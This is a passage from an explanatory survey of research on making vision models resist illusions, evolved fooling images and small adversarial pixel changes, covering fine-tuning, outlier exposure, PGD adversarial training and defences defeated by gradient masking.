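After fine-tuning, CLIP did better than the human participants on clothes and slightly better on animals. So a model can learn to detect hidden patterns in unprocessed pictures, at least when the test pictures resemble the training ones. Tu and colleagues based their training settings on those that had given poor results with LLaVA, so Qwen's weak result is less surprising.

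Some of CLIP's improvement evidently came from learning what handwritten digits look like, not from learning to handle illusions. The original CLIP recognised only 26% of *plain* handwritten digits, and training on hidden digits raised this to 92%. The same explanation can't account for the result for animals, because the original CLIP already recognised every plain animal.

Rostamkhani and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on blurred pictures. After fine-tuning, LLaVA's accuracy on hidden animals was 32.7% on the unprocessed pictures and 87.9% when a filter blurred them first. The original LLaVA scored 51.2% with the same filter. Fine-tuning had therefore made LLaVA much better at naming a shape once the filter had revealed it, but had done less to help it find the shape in an unprocessed scene. The filter slightly lowered fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy on animals, from 94.4% to 88.7%,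 so CLIP had apparently learned to find the shapes without it.

Fine-tuning also created new errors. The original BLIP-2 recognised every plain animal, but after training on hidden animals it recognised only 69.1%. On plain clothes, its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 43.9%. Training had therefore shifted part of BLIP-2's fooling set from scenes with hidden animals to ordinary pictures of animals. CLIP still recognised 99.6% of plain animals after its training, so this loss wasn't inevitable. Testing BLIP-2 only on illusions would not have revealed its lower accuracy on plain images.

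Rostamkhani and colleagues don't report testing any model on a collection it wasn't trained on. The CLIP model that learned to recognize hidden animals had clearly mastered that task, so trying it on hidden digits would have been a much better test of transfer than the one with Qwen.

For a product that has to catch hidden patterns, processing the picture may still be better than fine-tuning the model. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) describes a system that finds hidden hateful images by producing several processed versions of a picture and selecting among them. It scored 96.0% on the hidden digits, 85.5% on the clothes and 97.6% on the animals, a few points above the fine-tuned CLIP on each. Unlike the fine-tuned CLIP, the system was designed for a different kind of hidden content.

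### New scenes, and which part of the model to train

The four models in *Illusory VQA* differ in size, design and training, so the table can't show which of these differences made CLIP the best learner. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison by training the same model in several ways. Its dataset, IllusionBench, includes images of 16 kinds of object, such as airplanes, each hidden in 11 types of scene.

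They trained CLIP on five of the scene types (clouds, forests, oceans, origami and sand dunes) and tested it on the other six, which included cities, museums and underwater scenes. The objects' outlines were also new, so no airplane in the test had the same outline as one in training. This made the test harder than one on new pictures from the same mixture of scenes, although the 16 categories stayed the same.

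| What the training changed | Best average accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|
| The text prompts that CLIP compares with the picture | 13.62% |
| A simple classifier on top of CLIP's unchanged image encoder | 22.36% |
| All of the model's values | 73.00% |

Guessing would score about 6%. The first two methods left the image encoder unchanged, and neither did well. The encoder's output evidently didn't contain the hidden shape in a form that a simple classifier could use. Training the whole model changed the encoder too, and accuracy more than tripled.

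This may partly explain why LLaVA and Qwen learned so little from LoRA. If the image encoder loses the hidden shape, the language part of a VLM gets no information about it, however well it learns the list of possible answers. But the LoRA settings in both studies covered every linear layer, which may have included layers in the encoder, so the low learning rate could equally be the cause.

Putting solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights, didn't help much either. Hemmat and colleagues gave five VLMs up to eight solved examples from IllusionBench, and most still named the scene instead of the hidden shape. Vo and colleagues also found that examples helped little with altered pictures of familiar things.

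The 73% is the best evidence so far that training on illusions can shrink a model's fooling set beyond close copies of the training pictures. But the retrained CLIP missed about a quarter of the test pictures, while people identified 95.6% of a sample from the collection. IllusionBench also contains hidden company logos and icons, but Hemmat and colleagues used only the 16 kinds of object in this experiment. It is therefore unknown whether CLIP, which had learned to find an airplane in a new place, could also find a logo.

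### Colour illusions

In a hidden-pattern illusion people usually see the right answer, so the model can learn to do what they do. Colour illusions are different because they mislead people. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, built a collection of 19,000 pictures called RCID, half of them illusions and half controls. It covers three types of illusion:

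- In a *contrast* illusion, two patches of the same colour look different because one has a lighter background.
- In a *stripe* illusion, dark stripes change how the colours between them look.
- In a *filter* illusion, a tint over the whole picture removes a colour, but people still see it. A player's uniform may look red, for example, although the picture contains no red pixels.

Five people judged each picture. It counted as an illusion if it deceived at least three of them, and as a control if all five gave the answer that matched the pixels.

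Mao and colleagues first fine-tuned several open VLMs on controls alone, to make sure the models could compare colours. The models then got more than 75% of new controls right but did much worse on the illusions, so practice at comparing colours was not enough to prevent the errors.

They then added 4,000 illusions to the training data and fine-tuned LLaVA to give the answer that matched the pixels. It gave that answer more than 90% of the time on new contrast and stripe illusions. In another version, each picture came with two questions, one about the pixel values and one about what people see. The table shows how the model trained on both questions answered the pixel question.

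| Answers that matched the pixels | Contrast | Stripe | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA before training on illusions | 35.4% | 30.3% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA after training on both questions | 83.9% | 84.5% | 68.0% |

When the question was about human perception, the same model gave the human answer 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of illusion. It had learned to distinguish physical fact from appearance, whereas the original LLaVA gave almost the same answers to both kinds of question.

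These are large gains, but the test pictures were new examples of the three types used in training. Mao and colleagues don't report training on one type and testing on another, although their collection would make this easy. A model trained only on contrast illusions might do well on stripes, since both involve comparing two regions whose surroundings differ. Filter illusions would be a harder test because the model has to identify the colour of a single object.

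The figures in the table also cover only the illusions. Mao and colleagues don't report the retrained model's accuracy on controls, so it may have made some new errors on them, as GPT-5 did when Sun and colleagues told it to ignore what it remembered about classic illusions. But the training data included thousands of controls, which should have made such errors less likely.

### Networks with nothing to remember

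In Sun and colleagues' VI-Probe test, many errors on classic illusions come from models recalling the textbook answer. Recall can't explain all errors on colour illusions, because Mao and colleagues found similar errors in image-only networks that had never learned a textbook answer. They trained several such networks on 6,000 non-illusion pictures to classify which of two rectangles was darker, or whether they were equally dark. The networks classified more than 95% of new non-illusions correctly, but were less accurate on contrast illusions.

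Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that the visual part of a model has biases of its own. Their choice of training pictures suggests a simpler explanation. In a non-illusion, the rectangle that looks darker to people really is darker, so a network could do well in training by comparing each rectangle with its background, roughly as people do. Nothing in the data would penalise this rule. It would fail only on illusions, where the comparison gives the wrong answer.

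The networks' progress during training fits this explanation. Accuracy on non-illusions rose quickly, while accuracy on illusions went up and down, as one would expect if more than one rule fit the training data. Adding illusions to the data, as in the LLaVA experiment, would penalise the background rule, but not necessarily whatever rule fails on the next type of illusion.

### Matched pairs of classic illusions

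Wang and Wang recommend adding altered figures to the training data, but no one seems to have published a test of this remedy on a VLM for classic illusions yet.

*Leveraging Geometric Visual Illusions as Perceptual Inductive Biases for Vision Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, which used matched pairs for a different purpose. It tested whether training on illusions would make image classifiers better at recognising ordinary objects. The researchers drew five kinds of illusion, including the Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff figures, and made a matching control for each picture. They mixed some of these drawings into the training data for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

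Adding the illusions barely changed accuracy on the photographs. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of combining the two tasks and ran each ten times. ResNet-50, an older network design, averaged 85.11% without the illusions and at most 85.14% with them. A vision transformer, a newer design, rose from 87.24% to at most 87.59%. The transformer's gain is probably real, because a ten-run average would rarely move that far by chance, but it amounts to about one more correct answer per 300 photographs.

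When the photographs were only 32 pixels wide, the drawings lost most of their detail and the training sometimes reduced accuracy, in the worst case from 61.2% to 51.4%.

Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to say whether a drawing contained an illusion, and the classifiers were right 80% to 92% of the time. This task wouldn't have taught them to resist an illusion, because they could do it by looking for arrowheads or crossing lines, without comparing any lengths. The researchers also didn't test whether the classifiers became harder to fool. They didn't try any adversarial examples or leave one of the five illusions out of training to see whether training on the others helped with it.

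A dataset for Wang and Wang's remedy would need different pairs, with arrowheads in both pictures and equal lines in only one of them.

### Training on more general skills

Models can also be trained on the skills that illusions require instead of on the illusions themselves. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (2026) tests this approach on what it calls situational illusions, using the MSIBench benchmark. The training consisted of 1,630 exercises in describing scenes, locating objects and planning actions, none of them designed around an illusion. Every model improved on the illusion tasks, with an average gain of more than 10 points and a largest gain of over 20.

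The models had practised on the same sort of picture as the test used, though with different questions. Of the 1,000 training pictures, 600 came from MSIBench, and the test used the benchmark's other 304. Some of the apparent transfer from general skills to illusions may therefore come from this practice. Training a model only on the 400 ordinary photographs would show how much of the gain came from the skills.

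Work on other visual tasks gives less reason for optimism. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, in *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition*, fine-tuned VLMs to judge how physical objects will behave and to work out what caused what, two abilities that psychologists study in people. The full paper, *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025), describes training the models on pictures from an artificial world of cubes and testing them on towers of blocks taller or shorter than those in training.

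The models improved at the task they were trained on, and some of their answers became more like people's. But Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that these gains didn't carry over reliably to pictures that looked different, or from one of the two abilities to the other. Networks trained on one kind of image noise often have similar trouble generalizing to another.

In the cube world, the models' new skill was tied to the kind of picture they had learned it on, even though the pictures weren't misleading. This makes it less likely that Qwen's failure to find hidden animals after learning hidden letters is peculiar to illusions. But the study doesn't show why Qwen failed, because none of its tasks involved an illusion.

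## Adding a class of unrecognisable fooling images

The fine-tuning studies tested their retrained models on pictures made in advance, so they couldn't show whether a new search would find as many errors as before. Nguyen and colleagues had run such a search years earlier, using meaningless pictures they had evolved to fool image classifiers. They retrained a classifier with an extra label for these pictures, then tried to fool it again. When the classifier was trained on handwritten digits, different pictures fooled it. The same search was much less successful against a classifier trained on photographs, but they don't report trying any other search.

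### How evolution draws a fooling image

Nguyen and colleagues generated the pictures with an evolutionary algorithm. For each label, it stored the picture that had so far received the highest confidence from the classifier. At each step it picked one of these stored pictures at random, mutated it, and ran the classifier on the result. The new picture replaced the stored one for any label where it received higher confidence. A single run could therefore produce pictures for all thousand ImageNet labels.

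The small formulas that worked much better than mutating pixels were compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it at every position produces a whole picture. Its units apply simple functions, such as a sine wave, which produces stripes, or a bell curve, which produces mirror symmetry. Evolution starts with a very simple CPPN and gradually adds units and changes the connections. One mutation can alter the entire picture in an orderly way.

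CPPNs can also produce pictures that people recognise as real objects. Visitors to the website Picbreeder have bred some of these by choosing the pictures they like as parents for the next generation. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that evolution would produce recognisable pictures for their classifier too, but it produced patterns with one or two typical features of the label, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

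Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only what separates one label from another, and in doing so divides up the whole space of possible images, including the vast parts that contain no photographs. So a picture can lie deep inside the "baseball" region without looking like a baseball.

### The retraining loop

The experiment went as follows:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary images.
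2. Evolve CPPN pictures that it labels with high confidence.
3. Add these pictures to the training data under one new label, "fooling image".
4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged dataset.
5. Evolve pictures against the new classifier. If they fool it, return to step 3.

Half of the added images came from the first generation of evolution and half from the last, so the new class included both crude and finished patterns.

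Step 5 matters because some old fooling images stop working on any new network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. When images were evolved to fool one classifier, the other gave the same label to only about 64% of them. More than a third of the images therefore lost their label even though neither network had a fooling class.

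### Digits: the fooling images shift

For digits, the team used LeNet, a small classifier with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST. Within 200 generations, an evolutionary algorithm produced pictures that LeNet labelled as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%. The team added 6,000 fooling images to the 60,000 digits to train a second network, then 1,000 more for each further network, up to the fifteenth. By then the fooling class made up about a quarter of the training data.

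| MNIST network | Fooling images in its training data | Median confidence of newly evolved pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 99.96% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15% |

The figure dipped at the fourth network but was back at 97.55% at the fifth, so an experiment that stopped at the fourth would have appeared to show progress. There was another dip at the seventh network, and neither dip has an obvious cause.

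The fifteenth network had nevertheless learned its fooling class almost perfectly. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives its error rates with and without the fooling images, which imply that it got about 97 of 12,300 validation images wrong, 95 of them digits. It therefore missed only about 2 of the 2,300 fooling images, none of which were in its training data. A new search still produced images that fooled it with 99% confidence, which is a clear case of distribution shift.

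### Photographs: the same search gets harder

The ImageNet result was very different. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as an extra class in the training data of AlexNet, an image classifier, and retrained it once. The network's median confidence on newly evolved fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

The class of fooling images held about seven times as many pictures as an ordinary ImageNet class, and without this imbalance the retraining did not prevent fooling. Making the class larger did not help on MNIST.

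Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible, since a digit is a few strokes on a plain background, and a CPPN can draw strokes. Photographs have irregular detail that CPPN pictures mostly lack.

When given 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, the network put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen CPPN pictures like these. It had evidently learned the generator's general style and not just the patterns in its training data, which helps explain why a new search with the same generator did so badly.

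Nguyen and colleagues count those 45 answers as correct, because CPPNs did draw the pictures. But people had bred the Picbreeder images to look like something and named them, and the original classifier's top label was often related to the name. The retrained network rejected the images because of how they were drawn, not because they were meaningless, so these answers are new errors for someone who wants to know what a drawing shows.

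### The searches that nobody repeated

Nguyen and colleagues made fooling images in three ways, but they report repeating only CPPN evolution on the retrained network. Mutating individual pixels had produced pictures for 45 ImageNet labels with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent, which calculates how to change every pixel to raise the network's confidence in a label, had reached 99.99%. Neither method produces pictures in the CPPN style, so there is little reason to expect the retrained network to assign them to the new class.

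A different search might even have found more CPPN pictures. Evolution needs a path of intermediate pictures, each scoring a little higher than the last. If the retrained network puts most of these in the fooling class, evolution may get stuck even though fooling images still exist further on. The drop to 11.7% is good evidence that fooling AlexNet with evolved CPPN pictures became harder, but it doesn't show whether there were fewer fooling images or some had just become harder for evolution to reach. The team also did only one round on ImageNet, and on MNIST a single round would have been misleading if it had produced one of the dips.

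### The same remedy on CLIP

A later experiment shows that photographs alone don't guarantee success. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for single images that CLIP matches to many captions at once. CLIP rated one of these images a better match for the titles of ten famous artworks than the artworks themselves.

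The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with a special label for images unlike any real picture. Each training batch included one image of random noise and one fooling image, and an evolutionary search updated the fooling image after every step to keep up with the changing model. After this training, the noise and the original fooling image scored low. But when they started a new search from scratch, the resulting image scored about as high as real photographs usually do.

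The training made only one pass through the data at a very low learning rate, so more passes or a higher rate might have worked better. The images also came from one continuous search, which probably gave the model less variety than Nguyen's 9,000 images from many labels.

Freiberger and colleagues had more success with a change that involves no retraining. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and the lists for pictures occupy a separate region from the lists for captions. Moving the two regions closer together made CLIP harder to fool, but how much harder depended on the images tested. Fooling images made for the original model had outscored 98% to 100% of the real photographs for their target labels, but outscored only 1% to 3% after the change. New fooling images made for the altered model outscored 39% to 63%.

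### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the design of a very common type of network makes it extremely confident on some inputs far from its training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input.

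Suppose we take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, and each is convex, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on the score for label k is

f<sub>k</sub>(αx) = α(v<sub>k</sub> · x) + a<sub>k</sub>

where v<sub>k</sub> and a<sub>k</sub> are constants for that region. Confidence depends on the gaps between scores, and these gaps grow in proportion to α. With two labels whose scores rise at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and have equal constants, the gap is 0.2α. Confidence in the leading label is then 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. The theorem says that for almost every starting input, confidence in some label approaches 100%, unless two labels have exactly the same v in that region.

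Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence predictions can't catch these inputs, because the model's confidence on them is high. An added fooling class could catch them only if it were the winning label in every direction of input space, and training on examples from a few regions doesn't ensure that.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, however. Pixel values have a maximum, so a picture multiplied by 50 is no longer a valid picture. The theorem explains why nothing in the design of such a network lowers its confidence on inputs far from the training data, but experiments are needed to find out whether any valid image fools a particular network.

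### Training on outliers

An alternative to a new class is to train the classifier to be unsure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers on ordinary images together with a large, varied collection of outliers, meaning images that belong to none of the known labels. For image classifiers, the training minimised

−log(confidence in the right label of an ordinary image) + 0.5 × H(even split, output for an outlier)

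H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the classifier divides its confidence equally among all labels. A user can then treat any image that the classifier labels with low confidence as an outlier.

The benefit extended to new types of outlier. One classifier was trained to recognise ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, it wrongly flagged 34.9% of ordinary images, averaged over eight types of outlier. After outlier exposure this fell to 9.5%, although none of the eight types had appeared in training. A classifier of house numbers learned to reject emojis after training with only natural photographs as outliers.

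Outliers that resembled the known images were much harder to detect. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the false alarm rate on scenes from 69 other categories was 87.3% before outlier exposure and 87.5% after. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as training outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. They also tried adding a separate reject class, which worked less well than dividing confidence evenly among the known classes.

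Hein and colleagues searched for images that fool the retrained classifier, whereas none of the outliers above came from such a search. They trained one set of classifiers to be unsure about random noise, and another to be unsure about the most confidently classified image that a search could find near each noise image. The table shows the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, which can't be lower than 10%.

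| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on random noise | Training on searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by a new search | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of 100 other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on random noise removed all unwarranted confidence on new random noise, but almost none on noise that a search had altered to fool the model. Training on this searched noise also worked against a longer search, of 200 steps instead of 40, though both searches were of the same kind and had the same perturbation budget. This training did not reduce unwarranted confidence on photographs of other objects. On MNIST, training on random noise alone was enough to withstand the search, so digits are not always the harder case.

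### Recent tests of rejection

In most newer work, rejection depends on how the training outliers relate to later ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a classifier for keyboards and porcupines had an added class trained on cups and skyscrapers. The added class caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In a separate test, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% on known objects photographed or processed under changed conditions, and lowered the model's confidence on pictures it should have recognised.

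*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) got a far better result with an added class. Its classifier sorted photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class, and the added class contained 1,600 varied outliers. The classifier separated leaves almost perfectly from cars, textures and flowers, all from collections it hadn't trained on. Apple leaves look much alike, so "anything that isn't an apple leaf" is probably an easy class to learn, just as CPPN pictures were easy to tell from photographs. The task is harder when the known and unknown images are both varied photographs. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trained a classifier on 100 ImageNet classes, with 800 others as outliers, and standard outlier exposure still had a false positive rate of 69% when the true positive rate was 95%.

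Shah didn't test images optimised to get past the added class. *RODEO* (2025) tests optimised outliers, using an attack that alters images to fool the detector. It measures the chance that the detector ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random ordinary image, so guessing scores 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, a detector trained on noise scored 64.4% on unaltered images and 15.2% under attack. One trained on outliers generated to suit the dataset scored 87.4% and 70.2%. The same method failed on photographs of industrial products, where the attack cut its score from 61.5% to 14.9%. *HALO* (2025) describes another detector built to withstand attacks, including attacks of different strengths and attacks transferred from other models. The attack on RODEO's detectors starts from an existing picture and changes it within a fixed limit, so a detector that resists it may still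 be fooled by a search that can create a picture from nothing, as CPPN evolution does.

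## Adversarial training against small pixel changes

Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network only after each search for fooling images had finished. Adversarial training repeats the search at every training step, against the current network. Researchers have mostly applied it to adversarial examples that change each pixel of a photograph slightly. The altered picture keeps the photograph's label, so a program can make as many labelled training examples as needed.

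Good adversarial training reduces the number of images within the trained perturbation budget that fool the network, even when people design new searches to find them. But several early versions only appeared to work, because training had stopped the usual search from finding errors while leaving most of them in place.

### One step and many steps

A network's loss measures how wrong its output is for an image with a known label. An attack changes the image's pixels to raise this loss, which training lowers by adjusting the network's parameters. Most attacks choose the pixel changes using the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value increased.

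Goodfellow and colleagues altered their panda with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes the direction for each pixel from the sign of a single gradient:

x<sub>adv</sub> = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its right label, ε the budget, θ the network's values and L the loss.

A linear classifier with four pixels shows the arithmetic. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "3" and a negative one means "7". Suppose the weights are 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.2, and a picture of a 3 has pixel values of 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Its score is

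0.30 − 0.12 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.28

The attack has to lower this score to raise the loss. FGSM with ε = 0.1 darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others, so the pixel values become 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The score falls to 0.14, and the classifier still labels the image correctly. The drop is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.1 × 1.4.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If every weight had a size of 0.35, the average in this example, the drop would be 0.1 × 784 × 0.35 = 27.4. Each pixel still changes by only 0.1, but all the changes push the score the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by only about 0.1 × 0.35 × √784 ≈ 1. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real linear classifier of 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

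For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst change within the budget, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. In a neural network they vary, so the best direction at the original photograph may be a poor one slightly further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = Π(x<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> L(θ, x<sub>t</sub>, y)))

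If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the function Π moves it back to the limit. With steps of 0.04, PGD would lower the four-pixel score from 0.28 to 0.224, then 0.168, then 0.14, when the pixel changes reach the limit. PGD does no better than FGSM in this example, but it is often far stronger against neural networks. It usually starts from a random point within ε of the original, and an attacker can run it from many such points.

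### The training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ max<sub>δ</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every element of δ between −ε and ε

The inner part finds the change δ that raises the loss most for one image. The outer part finds network values that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E). If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack as an approximation:

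1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run several steps of PGD against the current network.
4. Adjust the network's values to lower the loss on the altered images.
5. Go on to the next batch. When an image comes round again, attack it afresh.

An attack with seven steps makes training about seven times slower.

Goodfellow and colleagues used an earlier form of this loop, with FGSM as the attack and half of the loss weight on unaltered images. On MNIST, it cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random pixel changes of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, which is consistent with the linear example, where random changes tend to cancel out.

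They also tested each network on images computed from the other. Images computed from the retrained network caused errors 40.9% of the time on the original, more than twice as often as on the retrained network itself, which looks as though retraining shrank the vulnerability. But images computed from the original network caused errors 19.6% of the time on the retrained one, slightly more often than images computed from the retrained network itself. An attack computed from the network it targets has more information and should cause more errors, so this was an early hint that FGSM was no longer finding the worst changes.

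### Training on old adversarial images

"Adversarial training" sometimes also means adding a fixed batch of adversarial images to the training data. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) describes a network retrained this way. The network resisted about 90% of the adversarial images it had trained on, but it was easy to make new ones that fooled it.

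*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compares the two methods using logistic regression, a linear classifier like the one above. One version trained on ten fixed PGD copies of the data, made against an ordinary model, and the other trained on fresh PGD examples. At the larger of two budgets, new attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time against the first version and 1.6% of the time against the second.

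The linear example suggests why, since an attack on a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights. If the training images all contain changes aimed at the old weights, the new classifier can learn weights that make those changes harmless, but a new attack will be based on the signs of the new weights.

Training on a mix of fixed and fresh images can still leave a model vulnerable to a strong attack. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) proposed training on multi-step images made against an earlier network, together with fresh one-step images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that a model trained this way had 16% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with over 70% for PGD training with the same limit on pixel changes.

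A fixed dataset can still help if it is designed for robustness. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) describes a method that optimises the images so that ordinary training on them produces a robust classifier. On MNIST, this raised accuracy under attack from 8.3% to 52.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.2. Ordinary training on adversarial images generated in advance from a robust classifier did badly. The illusion datasets used to fine-tune vision-language models are also fixed, but they were not optimised in this way.

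### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples. For each example, they chose the maximum pixel change at random, because a network trained with one fixed maximum became robust only to changes of that size. Their attack, a variant of FGSM, moves the image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

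| Accuracy on ImageNet, budget 16/255 | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step attack | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step attack towards the least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Multi-step attack away from the right label | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The training nearly solved the problem for the one-step attack but gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks, which made the same kind of change under the same size limit. Testing only the one-step attack would have missed this failure. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples and got no benefit. They suspected that networks would need to be much larger to benefit from it.

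They avoided standard FGSM because of an effect they called label leaking. A network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images, so the changes made the images easier to classify. FGSM uses the right label to compute each change, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the right label. The cascade training paper reports leaking even in that case, and attributes it to one-step training in general.

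In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained why one-step training fails. A network can lower its loss on FGSM images either by resisting harmful changes or by changing its gradients so that FGSM finds only weak changes. In the second case, called gradient masking, the gradient no longer leads to the inputs that fool the network.

They tested Kurakin and colleagues' network by moving each image a small random distance before taking the single step. With the same total budget, this raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Images computed from this network also worked less well on other networks. On an undefended Inception v4, they caused errors 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images from an ordinarily trained version of Kurakin and colleagues' network. This suggests that training had weakened the images computed from the network, and had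 not only taught it to resist the attack.

To estimate the size of the space of fooling images around each picture, Tramèr and colleagues also counted the perpendicular directions in which a change of fixed size caused an error. With the ordinary network, they found more than 50 such directions for 30% of pictures. After one-step training, about 80% of pictures had none, but most of the others had at least 90. The search follows the gradient, so gradient masking could explain many of the zeros.

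Their remedy was to generate some of the training images using other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network can't influence. On images transferred from unfamiliar networks, the worst error rate fell from 40.8% to about 34%. A larger network trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers couldn't inspect the defences. The method gave no extra protection against attackers who could compute gradients on the network itself. For transferred images, *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) found no clear winner between training on a fixed set of attacks and training against an attacker that adapts. Training on a fixed set is evidently much less of a handicap when later attacks aren't aimed at the trained network.

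### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues got much better results by using PGD during training. For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide network with seven PGD steps of 2/255 each, limiting the total change to each pixel value to 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

| Test images for the PGD-trained network | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| PGD, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
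| FGSM, computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD with 7 steps, computed on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, computed on the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD with a different loss function and 30 steps | 46.8% |

Adversarial images made for an ordinary network hardly affected this one, so testing only on them would have suggested almost complete success. A fresh search against this network fooled it on more than half of the pictures. That is still a great improvement, because strong attacks reduce ordinary networks to about 0% accuracy with pixel changes limited to this size. The search succeeded much less often and changing the loss function did not restore its success, which are both signs of shrinkage.

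To test whether PGD was missing most of the fooling images, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few pictures. The final losses clustered closely, and none was much higher than the rest. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their experiments can't rule out isolated fooling images that gradient-based attacks would miss.

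Network size also mattered. Small networks could learn the task from unaltered images, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Larger networks were more accurate under attack. On MNIST, where the task is easier, the PGD-trained network classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.3.

The following year, researchers scaled PGD training up to ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes a run on 53 machines, each with its own graphics processor. The paper also proposes a defence that later attacks defeated.

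### Defences that hid their errors

Gradient masking turned out to be common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose inventors had claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on a form of masking caused by the defence's own design, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping pixel changes within the limits set in the original claims.

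One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. This conversion happens in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the conversion with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had appeared to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack cut this to 30%, less than PGD training achieves without the encoding.

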